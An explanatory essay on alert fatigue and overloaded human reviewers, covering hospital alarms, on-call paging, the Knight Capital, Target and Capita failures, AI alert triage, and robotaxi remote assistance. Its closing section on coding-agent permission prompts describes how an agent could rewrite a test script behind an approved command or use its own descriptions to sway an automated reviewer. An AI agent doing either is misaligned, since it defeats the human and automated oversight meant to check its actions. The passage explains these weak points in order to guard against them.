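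The law may also discourage hospitals and software companies from removing alerts. PSNet cites a 2016 commentary which noted that developers were reluctant to remove warnings because they could be held liable if a patient was harmed without one. If they keep the alert and a doctor ignores it, the doctor is more likely to be blamed. Researchers have since made progress on lists of warnings that are safe to remove or make less intrusive, which could give developers some legal protection. PSNet's editors, who last reviewed their advice in 2024, found no consensus on the best way to combat alert fatigue.

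## On-call engineers and security analysts

Engineers who run online services can often repair the software that keeps setting off their alarms, whereas hospital staff can adjust a monitor but have less control over the patient's condition. Some engineers' employers also limit how many emergencies one person should handle.

### How paging works

A page is an alert sent directly to one person's phone for immediate action. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* distinguishes pages from tickets, which join a queue of work, and from email alerts. Security teams often use numbered priorities instead, typically from P1 (critical) to P5 (minor). No common standard defines these levels, according to the ICO's *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice*, a decision by the UK's data-protection regulator. The same alert could therefore be rated P2 at one company and P3 at another.

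Engineers take turns being on call. Google puts one engineer in charge of pages at a time, partly to avoid the bystander effect, in which each member of a group assumes that someone else will respond (Google's *Dealing with Interrupts*). That engineer acknowledges the page and starts work on the problem, typically within five minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems (Google's *Being On-Call*). These response times are based on how much downtime the company will accept. A service that must work 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in three months, so an engineer who takes five minutes to respond has about eight left to find and fix the fault.

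If the first engineer doesn't acknowledge the page within a set time, the system pages a backup. *Rules for a healthy on-call rotation*, an engineer's guide, recommends next paging everyone on the team at that site, and then the engineer at another site who has just finished a turn on call, because the next in line may not know what has been happening. The guide's author also arranged never to commute at the same time as the backup, since neither could have answered a page while travelling.

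Google wants engineers to spend no more than a quarter of their time on call and assumes that two are on call at once, so a team at a single site needs at least eight for round-the-clock cover.

### Two incidents per shift

Google limits on-call engineers to two incidents per 12-hour shift because it found that an incident takes six hours on average. That time includes finding the cause, repairing the damage, writing a report and fixing the underlying bugs.

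The limit is a maximum, and Google wants a typical shift to have no incidents at all, because the average must be well below the limit for shifts to rarely exceed it. If incidents arrive at random and average two per shift, about a third of shifts will have three or more. That share falls to about 8% if they average one per shift, and to between 1% and 2% if they average one every two shifts.

An incident is one underlying problem, however many alerts it sets off, so Google groups related alerts and aims for close to one alert per incident. Its limit comes from experience with problems that take hours to investigate, so it doesn't directly apply to approval prompts that take a minute each.

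Google also has a rule about what may interrupt an engineer: "Every page response should require intelligence." If the right response is always the same, software should carry it out. A page should also be urgent, call for action and concern a new problem. Google admits that this is partly an aspiration. The reason for the rule is that its engineers say they can react with urgency only a few times a day before they tire. Repeated alerts also encourage bad guesses. If an alert goes off four times in a week and the first three had an outside cause, the engineer is tempted to blame the same cause for the fourth.

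The team that ran Bigtable, Google's data-storage service, received so many pages and emails about slow performance that it often missed the problems that affected users. The team temporarily turned off the email alerts and relaxed its performance target, then used the time it gained to repair the software so that fewer faults would occur.

Engineers who get too few pages can also lose touch with the system and discover gaps in their knowledge only during an emergency. Google keeps its teams small enough for everyone to be on call at least once or twice a quarter, and runs practice exercises.

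### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The broker handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes how the loss happened.

Knight was installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. A technician copied it to seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held Power Peg, a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg filled a customer's order by sending out smaller ones, and it relied on a counter to stop. Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Orders with that setting therefore started Power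 Peg on the eighth server, without a working counter to stop it.

The first signs came at about 8:01, when Knight began processing orders for pre-market trading. By the time the market opened at 9:30, an internal system had sent a group of employees 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

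The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had monitored the emails. That is plausible, since Knight had 89 minutes to find one faulty server. But someone would also have had to understand the message, which mentioned a function unused for nine years and didn't indicate the danger. A single page to a named engineer, warning that retired trading code was active on a live server, would have been far more useful than 97 emails to a group.

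Once the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

This time, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account as soon as trading began. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, raised no automatic alerts and could not stop orders. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market, so its technology staff searched for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

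If Knight's loss had built up evenly, it would have grown by about $10 million a minute, so an engineer who met Google's five-minute response time would have started work with about $50 million already lost. Knight needed a person to read a warning before the market opened and an automatic stop after that. It already had such a stop for some of one trading group's strategies.

### Target and the alert that changed hands

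Staff at the American retailer Target noticed a warning of an attack in 2013, but the company did not learn of the theft until the US Department of Justice told it on 12 December. The attackers had entered its network on 12 November, reportedly with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. On 30 November they installed software to move stolen card data out of the company, and Target's new detection tool, made by the security firm FireEye, raised urgent alerts. It raised more when the attackers updated their software around midnight on 2 December, the day they began moving the data out. They took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

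This timeline comes from *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report based largely on press coverage and outside analyses and published before Target had finished its own investigation. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) adds, citing press coverage, that Target's security centre in Bangalore received the alarm and escalated it to the centre in Minneapolis, which took no action.

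If Target had measured only whether someone responded to the alarm, the Bangalore team's response would have counted as a success. A safer system keeps an escalated alert open in the sender's queue until the recipient accepts it, and pages someone else if the recipient doesn't.

The alert gave Target's team in Minneapolis little information. It carried the generic label "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee's staff thought Target's analysts might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. But Target's antivirus software had also detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. Detections by two separate tools on one server are much stronger evidence than either alone, as with the neighbouring utilities' phone calls to FirstEnergy.

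FireEye's tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had turned that function off. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a blog post, quotes a Reuters story in which two experts said that most FireEye customers did the same, because the tool sometimes mistook legitimate data for malware and blocked email or web traffic. That was a reasonable choice, but it meant a person had to act to stop the malware. Target's staff had about two days between the first FireEye alert and the start of the theft.

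### Fifty-eight hours at Capita

Capita, a British outsourcing company, repeatedly missed its target for responding to security alerts. On 22 March 2023 an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. A high-priority alert followed within ten minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to quarantine the device, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). By then an intruder had reached other parts of the network. A week after the download, they copied nearly a terabyte of data, including personal information on 6.6 million people.

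The alert was a P2, the second of Capita's four levels, and Capita aimed to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within an hour. That target was sensible given an industry estimate, cited by the ICO, that intruders take just under two hours on average to move from the first computer to another. The ICO thought isolating the device within four hours would probably have prevented the later stages of the attack, according to Ropes & Gray's *UK's ICO Issues a £14 Million Fine for Poor Data Security*.

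Inside Privacy's *ICO Fines Capita £14 Million Over 2023 Data Breach* reports that Capita is understood to have had one security analyst per shift, and that it did not classify or escalate the alert properly. With one analyst on duty, no colleague on the shift could pick up an alert that the analyst missed. Capita had fallen well short of its response-time targets for at least six months before the attack. It has since doubled its number of analysts.

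### True alarms with harmless causes

Adding analysts would help less if most of their work was pointless. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven security centres, about the alerts they received. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often reported security events that had not happened, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming. Some worked in centres that received more than 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts.

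The 99% in the paper's title comes from one interviewee, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". One survey respondent found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, while another judged 50 in 200 to be legitimate.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a false positive. The interviewees distinguished a false alarm, in which no security event occurred, from what one of them called a "benign trigger". In a benign trigger, the tool detects what it was built to detect, but the cause is harmless or the organisation has decided to accept it. For example, a tool may warn about an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because its older systems need it. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers, though they relied on analysts' accounts and did not count alarms themselves.

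Better detection rules can fix many false alarms. One analyst described a customer that sold furniture apparently called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts could not turn the rule off, because a real attack would use the same words. A better rule would check whether the words formed part of a command.

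More accurate rules don't help with benign triggers, because the rule is already right. The company can remove the cause by updating Java, or tell the tool to ignore that computer. Ignoring the computer is quicker, but it may hide a real attack on the outdated software. An exception should therefore cover as little as possible and expire after a set time.

Other benign triggers could be avoided if colleagues shared information. One team traced a flood of unusual network traffic to a new security tool that nobody had told them about. An analyst who had been misled when a customer's traffic stopped on Fridays learned to check customers' working hours.

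Analysts may also pass on alarms they doubt. Some who worked for outside customers reported pressure to escalate anything suspicious because they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines. The customer then has to sort through the alarms.

The sample was small and not random, and five of the seven centres were in Britain, so these findings are better at explaining why analysts dismiss alarms than at measuring how often they do. In a later field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees' decisions were correct in 83% of cases, but they could rarely justify them correctly. Anyone who later reviews such decisions, or trains software on them, may therefore have a verdict without a sound reason for it.

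### What AI triage has changed

Triage means sorting alerts by whether they need attention. AI can help by explaining alerts to a person or by deciding which ones a person sees.

Security analysts mostly used language models for help with understanding and seldom for the decision itself, according to 2025 research cited in *REFINE* (2026). *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that at one organisation, 31% of analysts' queries were about understanding, analysing or writing commands. Such help can shorten the work on each alert, but people still have to handle every one.

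Automated investigation saves more effort. *DrP* (2025) describes a system at Meta that gathers evidence as soon as an alert arrives. In three simulated cases, it cut the number of steps an engineer had to take by a factor of 4 to 20, and the engineer only had to read the results. The diagnosis can still be wrong, though, and an engineer who hasn't done the investigation is less likely to notice a mistake.

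*Agentic Observability* (2026) compares 72 occurrences of a single alert about badly formatted web content at Adobe before the company introduced its AI system with 72 afterwards. Engineers had triaged 44 of the earlier ones (61.1%) and left the other 28 alone. The AI system produced a diagnosis for 66 of the later ones (91.6%). These figures don't show whether the diagnoses were right or whether anyone acted on them. The alert also went off about six times a week and called for much the same response each time, so by Google's rule it should never have interrupted an engineer. It would be better to check the formatting before publication.

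*AlertGuardian* (2026) reports a much larger reduction. An unnamed company began using the paper's system in February 2024 to filter alerts from its cloud services, and the daily number fell from 300,000 to about 15,000. The system then examines the remaining alerts minute by minute and contacts an engineer only if it judges one is needed.

Its accuracy figures leave room for serious misses. For critical alerts, the filter had an F1 score of 0.92. This score combines precision (the share of alerts marked critical that really are) with recall (the share of critical alerts that it catches):

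F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With a score of 0.92, the filter could have perfect recall, or it could have perfect precision and a recall of only 85%, so it could be missing up to about 15% of critical alerts. The later decision on whether to contact an engineer was 98% accurate. At one decision a minute, about 29 decisions a day would be wrong. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of those errors were needless interruptions and how many were emergencies that no engineer heard about. If only 2% of minutes needed a response, a system that never contacted anyone would also be 98% accurate.

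The evidence from security is mixed. *CORTEX* (2025) cites earlier systems that reduced analysts' work with few missed threats, including one that learned from analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts automatically. But *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026) concludes that existing automated methods have not reliably kept both missed attacks and unnecessary escalations low. As with drug warnings, one difficulty is that software that learns from people's past dismissals also learns their mistakes. A test based on the same records will count those mistakes as correct.

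AI triage has clearly reduced the number of alerts that people have to read. There is much less evidence that fewer real problems go unnoticed, and some misses are probably harder to notice now. An alert that software has wrongly closed looks like finished work, whereas one that a busy analyst never opens stays in the queue, where a manager can see how old it is.

AI triage may still be the better choice. Suppose a security centre receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real, and its analysts can check 500. If they choose at random, they will see a real one about every two days. If software instead closes 9,500 alerts, including one of the real ones, and passes on the other 500, the analysts will see nine real alerts a day. But they will have no reason to look for the one the software closed.

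Checking a random sample of closed alerts would find such misses slowly. If analysts rechecked 100 a day, they would find a wrongly closed one about every 95 days. Simulated attacks would reveal the problem faster. If the centre ran 100 and the software closed 10 of the resulting alerts, the centre would know it was missing roughly a tenth of such attacks. The simulations would need to include methods that were not in the software's training data, or the result would overstate its performance against a new attacker.

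## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for help

Companies that run robotaxis employ remote staff to respond when the vehicles request help. Unlike a security alert in a queue, a robotaxi waiting for an answer may be blocking a traffic lane. In San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested help at once that the staff fell behind. In Austin about three weeks later, a car received a wrong answer. In Wuhan, China, in March 2026, about a hundred cars stopped on the road, and one passenger took half an hour to reach customer service.

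### What the car asks and what the person sees

In remote assistance, a person at a distance advises a driverless vehicle, which still drives itself. This differs from remote driving, in which the person controls the steering and brakes. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US robotaxi market, uses remote assistance, which its *Fleet response* (2024) compares to phoning a friend.

In early 2026, seven companies described their remote staff in reply to questions from Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. Aurora's driverless trucks may ask staff about an unusual road closure, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Waymo's letter mentions simple jobs, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean, and harder ones, such as suggesting a path around an obstacle. When a May Mobility vehicle proposes a manoeuvre outside its normal driving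 behaviour, staff can approve it.

At Zoox, which Amazon owns, the remote worker's screen shows what the car's sensors detect and what the car will do next. Waymo's agents work from a shared pool rather than watching particular cars. The system passes each request to a free agent with the right training, and the exchange typically lasts seconds. Tesla goes further than the others by letting its staff drive a car remotely, as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

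Waymo told Markey that its cars keep making their own driving decisions while they wait for an agent to answer, and that they resolve the "vast majority" of their questions before one does. A car that asks about a blocked lane may find a way through by the time someone looks at the video. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis in the state, that when a car asks for confirmation at an intersection where the traffic lights have failed, it stays put until it gets a reply.

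This affects which level of automation a car qualifies for. The industry's scale puts a car at level 4 if it can get itself to safety without a person, and at level 3 if it needs someone to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver would not.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but sometimes they asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go.

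The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars handled the outage for several hours. At about 17:00, requests for help rose far above normal. Agents took longer to reply, and some cars waited at intersections with dead signals, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 17:55 and began parking its cars or calling them back to their depots. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up.

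The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three of the stopped Waymos hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative had told the state regulator in January that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

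City staff then had trouble reaching Waymo. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that staff called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, said the law requires an answer within 30 seconds. The mayor reached Waymo's executives almost at once through his own contacts, but a fire crew can't do that. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline, so the hotline was least available when the city most needed it.

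SFCTA's account of the hearing also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, not cars. Waymo's filing to the state regulator lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car needed outside help to proceed. According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 23:00, an average of about two such stops per car.

The count includes some stops unrelated to dark signals, such as cars stuck in ordinary traffic, and Waymo noted that it can't always tell whether a car needed the help. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, someone had to fetch the car, which is consistent with SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo had at first treated the number of stops as confidential. It still declined to tell the hearing how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, which would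 measure the harm better than the number of stops.

### How a small shortage becomes a long wait

An example with mostly invented numbers shows how quickly such a queue can grow. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026. If each agent takes 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 140 a minute. Suppose 1,500 cars are driving through a blackout, and each drives for five minutes after an answer before it needs help again.

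If the agents are busy all the time, the cars as a group get 140 answers a minute, so each of the 1,500 cars gets one every 1,500 ÷ 140 = 10.7 minutes. Five of those minutes are driving. The car spends the other 5.7 minutes standing still:

time to clear a request = (number of cars ÷ answers per minute) − driving time between requests

San Francisco had 829 cars, not 1,500, and not all of them were in the area at the same time. With 829, the time to clear a request drops to 0.9 minutes. But small changes to the other assumptions bring the long waits back.

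| Cars | Agents available | Time per answer | Driving time between requests | Time to clear a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 70 | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 5.7 minutes |
| 829 | 70 | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| 829 | 40 | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| 829 | 70 | 60 seconds | 5 minutes | 6.8 minutes |
| 829 | 70 | 30 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Under the assumptions in the first two rows, the agents can keep up with about 770 cars if requests arrive evenly. Above that number, every 140 extra cars add a minute to everyone's wait. An outage only slightly larger than one the company handled with no sign of trouble could therefore cause a serious backlog. Waymo says its confirmation checks worked well in earlier, smaller outages.

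The real waits could have been shorter or longer than these. Waymo has not published how often its cars request help. If the cars cancel most requests before an agent answers, the agents have less work than the example assumes. But the 70 agents serve every city where Waymo operates, and each can take only the kinds of request they have trained for, so fewer than 70 may have been free to help in San Francisco.

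A backlog can also lead to more requests. Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. He suspects that companies in this industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when staff are overloaded. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, a car parked safely at the kerb may get help before one blocking a fire engine. The blocked traffic then causes more robotaxis to stop and request help.

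A company could hire more remote staff. In the example with 829 cars, 76 agents instead of 70 would eliminate the queue, but 1,500 cars would require 137. Paying that many people to wait for a rare blackout would be expensive. The company could instead take cars off the road before the queue forms. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

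Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars started having problems. He told Fortune that what happened during the blackout was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software fault. Waymo told the hearing that it had not stopped sooner because it wanted riders to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when the lights would return were too optimistic. Waymo could have stopped accepting new trips at 17:00 and let the current ones finish. This would have reduced the number of cars on the road, though perhaps not fast enough to prevent all the delays.

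Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about failed signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, a Waymo manager said (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars.

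If the cars can cross dark intersections safely without help, most of those requests were like hospital alarms that require no action, and removing them is better than hiring more people to approve them. But the change also removes a check that may occasionally have stopped a car from crossing at the wrong moment. Waymo would need to show how often agents told cars not to proceed, and whether those decisions were right.

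The new setting also covers only a kind of emergency that Waymo has already experienced. An earthquake might leave rubble in the road, close bridges and knock out mobile networks, each of which would raise different questions. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake.

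### Stranded passengers in Wuhan

Passengers in Wuhan needed help when robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu began stopping in the middle of roads at around 21:00 on 31 March 2026. Police said more than 100 stopped and blamed a "system malfunction", according to Courthouse News' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road while traffic passed on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out.

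FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), which relays an interview by Red Star News, describes a passenger whose car stopped just after turning a corner. The screen showed instructions to stay inside with the seat belt fastened and a notice that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button. An employee answered within about 20 seconds, blamed a network fault, offered a refund and said help was on the way. The door opened normally, and the passenger walked off.

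In 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a passenger describes pressing the SOS button repeatedly and having the system hang up each time. The passenger got through only after calling the company's ordinary customer-service number more than 20 times, and the rescue team still had not arrived.

A livestreamer called Luka was about 15 minutes into a robotaxi ride when the car stopped on an expressway. He told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Insurance Journal, that he needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, who asked him to stay in the car. After an hour he phoned the police, and they got someone to move the car out of danger. He got out nearly two hours after it had stopped.

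Even the passengers who reached an employee got little help. Customer service could reassure them and promise a rescue team, but could not move the car. The passenger near the corner could get out because the door opened and the car had stopped somewhere safe enough, but Luka needed a driver. For an SOS button to be useful, the company needs staff close enough to reach a stranded car, as well as staff to answer the phone.

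The telephone lines probably had the same problem as Waymo's hotline, since every stranded passenger needed help at once. If 100 passengers called a centre where ten employees spent five minutes on each call, the last ten callers would wait 45 minutes. Anyone who hung up and redialled would lose their place and might wait longer.

According to FintecDaily, Baidu had still not published the cause by early September. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary, attributes the incident to a loss of communication between the cars and Baidu's servers, which made the cars stop where they were. If the SOS buttons used the same connection, that might explain why some failed, but not why others worked. An emergency button should have its own connection so that it can work when the car loses contact with the servers.

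The commentary also reports several rear-end collisions, although the police recorded no injuries. Waymo and Aurora say that their vehicles can pull over without human help. Neither company's letter shows how well that works when many vehicles lose contact at once, or on a road with no hard shoulder.

Baidu suspended its service across Wuhan the next day. The city's transport bureau began an inquiry and promised to publish the results. National regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April and ordered a safety review of the whole industry. They began issuing licences again in July, according to DIGITIMES's *百度事故後完成安全審查 中國恢復核發Robotaxi營運許可* (2026). By early August, people in some outer districts of Wuhan could order Baidu's robotaxis again.

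A draft national safety standard completed in June deals with the problem more directly. It would require a self-driving system to handle the situation with its own equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A company could still use remote staff, but it could not rely on them to get a car out of danger.

### The wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, reached a person who was present and able to answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. (The NTSB is the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

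At about 7:55 a school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus signaling this way. The Waymo, which was empty and coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles drove past it on the bus's side of the road.

The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another vehicle passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

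The car had detected the danger, stopped, and asked a clear, relevant question. If it had waited for the bus to leave, it would have obeyed the law. The NTSB has not established why the agent answered no. The agent may have misread the video, seen a poor picture, or answered too quickly. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and speed, so an investigator would want to know how long this one looked at the screen.

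All seven companies promised Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and the Austin case is a hard test of that promise. Zoox said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo described a real case in which an agent suggested a path to one of its cars, but the car had detected a cyclist about to cross that path and waited until the road was clear.

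That example works because the car could check the advice against its own sensors. In Austin, the car asked about something its sensors had not settled, so it could hardly use them to reject the agent's answer.

Suppose, for illustration, that the car estimates a 70% chance that the bus's signals are active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. If an agent answers "No", the chance drops to about 4.5%. It would stay above 50% only if the car's estimate had been above 98% before it asked, and then the car would have had little reason to ask.

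Even a 4.5% chance of active signals is a good reason for the car to stay put, because waiting for a school bus takes a minute or two, while passing one could kill a child. One option is to require two agents to answer "No" before the car moves, so that a single "Yes" keeps it stopped. If the agents make mistakes independently, two "No" answers would reduce the chance of active signals to about 0.1%. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because both agents would be looking at the same video.

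Cars can also be too cautious about following advice. Smith raises the possibility that during the San Francisco blackout, agents suggested moves that the cars refused to make. Waymo's explanation was a backlog of requests, so refusals probably weren't the main problem. Still, a car that rejects advice too readily will be difficult to move when it is blocking a fire engine. Whether a car needs a second opinion should therefore depend on the question. One agent is enough to judge whether a seat is clean, because a wrong answer does little harm.

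The companies' claim is more convincing for advice about where to drive than for answers about what the car is looking at. A single case can't show how often agents get such questions wrong, or how often cars have rightly ignored their answers. Waymo logs every exchange, so it could calculate both rates, but it treats its records of individual incidents as confidential.

### The recall that did not end the problem

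The Austin incident was one of a series. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the city's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars and that schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over a software fault that could make them pass a stopped school bus after first slowing or stopping. Waymo said it had finished installing the recall's software update on 17 November, so the car that received the wrong answer in January was driving after the fix.

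NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the update was good enough. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the work was complete. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

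It is unclear how many of the later incidents involved a remote agent. If agents' mistakes contributed to several of them, Waymo would also have to change its training, the agents' screens or the rule for acting on a "No". A better detector would not stop a car from accepting a wrong answer, unless the detector became so reliable that the car no longer needed to ask.

Waymo could also have avoided the question. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and that Waymo refused. He suggests that it could have put safety drivers in its cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep away from the buses. Any of these measures would have protected students while Waymo worked on the software, though its service would have suffered somewhat.

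### What the Senate inquiry found

Senator Edward J. Markey's office published *Remote Back Seat Operators* on 31 March 2026, the same day as the Wuhan failure. The report criticises all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is little indication of how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most of them alone, and that competitors could learn from the figure.

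Both points are reasonable, but how long cars will wait in an emergency depends on the number of requests as well as the number of staff. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and ask each company to show that it could handle a sudden tenfold rise in requests.

Waymo was the only one of the seven with remote staff abroad. About half of the roughly 70 agents on duty at any time were in the Philippines, and the rest were in Arizona and Michigan. Together they supported about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 each. The overseas agents need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. The company replied that it trains them in local American road rules, that all its agents retrain every six months, and that only its US staff handle collisions and other complex emergencies.

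Markey's office uses the Austin case to ask whether the agent had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, which rules out an overseas connection as the cause and makes the lack of a US licence an unlikely explanation. The inquiry's concerns about overseas staff may be valid for other reasons, such as data security, but this case does not support them. It suggests that moving every remote job to the United States would not be enough to prevent wrong answers.

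The inquiry also compared network delays, which varied between companies:

| Company | One-way delay between vehicle and staff |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds, up to 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds for US staff, 250 for staff abroad |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from vehicle to staff, 80 in return |
| Zoox | Up to 333 milliseconds at worst |
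| Aurora and Tesla | No figures |

Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Waymo replies that the car drives itself and checks whether conditions have changed before it acts on advice. The extra tenth of a second for an agent in the Philippines is small compared with the "matter of seconds" that Waymo says an average answer takes, or the two minutes or more that cars stood still in San Francisco. Network delay is a more serious concern at Tesla, whose staff can drive the car, and Tesla gave no figures.

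Shifts and breaks varied too. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, three or four days in a row. Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours at their desks and get two 15-minute breaks plus lunch. Waymo lets agents log out when they are tired and passes their work to someone else. That should help on a normal day, but in a blackout each agent who takes a break makes the queue longer for the rest. None of the letters includes data on how accuracy changes over a shift, which would be the most useful evidence for setting a limit on shift length.

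Markey, a Democrat, asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and said he was drafting legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In February, Carter (2026), a Republican congressman, had urged the Department of Transportation to look into remote staff abroad. No federal standards governed remote assistance when Markey published his report.

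The NTSB's investigation may explain the agent's answer in Austin. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB can recommend that Waymo, other companies and regulators make changes, but it can't require them to. Koopman notes that NHTSA has failed to respond satisfactorily to many of the NTSB's earlier recommendations on automated vehicles.

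## Permission prompts that are approved without being read

Waymo's remote agents answer requests as their main job, but developers who use coding agents answer approval prompts in the middle of other work, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Evidence from 2026 suggests that many developers approve these prompts without reading them.

### What the developer sees

When Claude Code needs permission to run a command, it pauses and shows a box. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent has proposed running `npm test`. The box shows that command, a short explanation that it runs the project's tests, and a notice that the developer has to approve it. The developer can approve the command once, approve it and stop being asked about similar commands, approve it and let an automated reviewer decide from now on, or refuse. A yes or no can include a comment for the agent. Commands that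 only read, such as listing files or searching text, usually run without a prompt.

The permission prompt doesn't show what the command will do. `npm test` runs whatever script the project lists as its test, so if the agent has rewritten that script, the developer approves the new version while looking at the same two words. The developer also sees a description of the command, but it isn't a safeguard because the agent writes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that the company hides such descriptions from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

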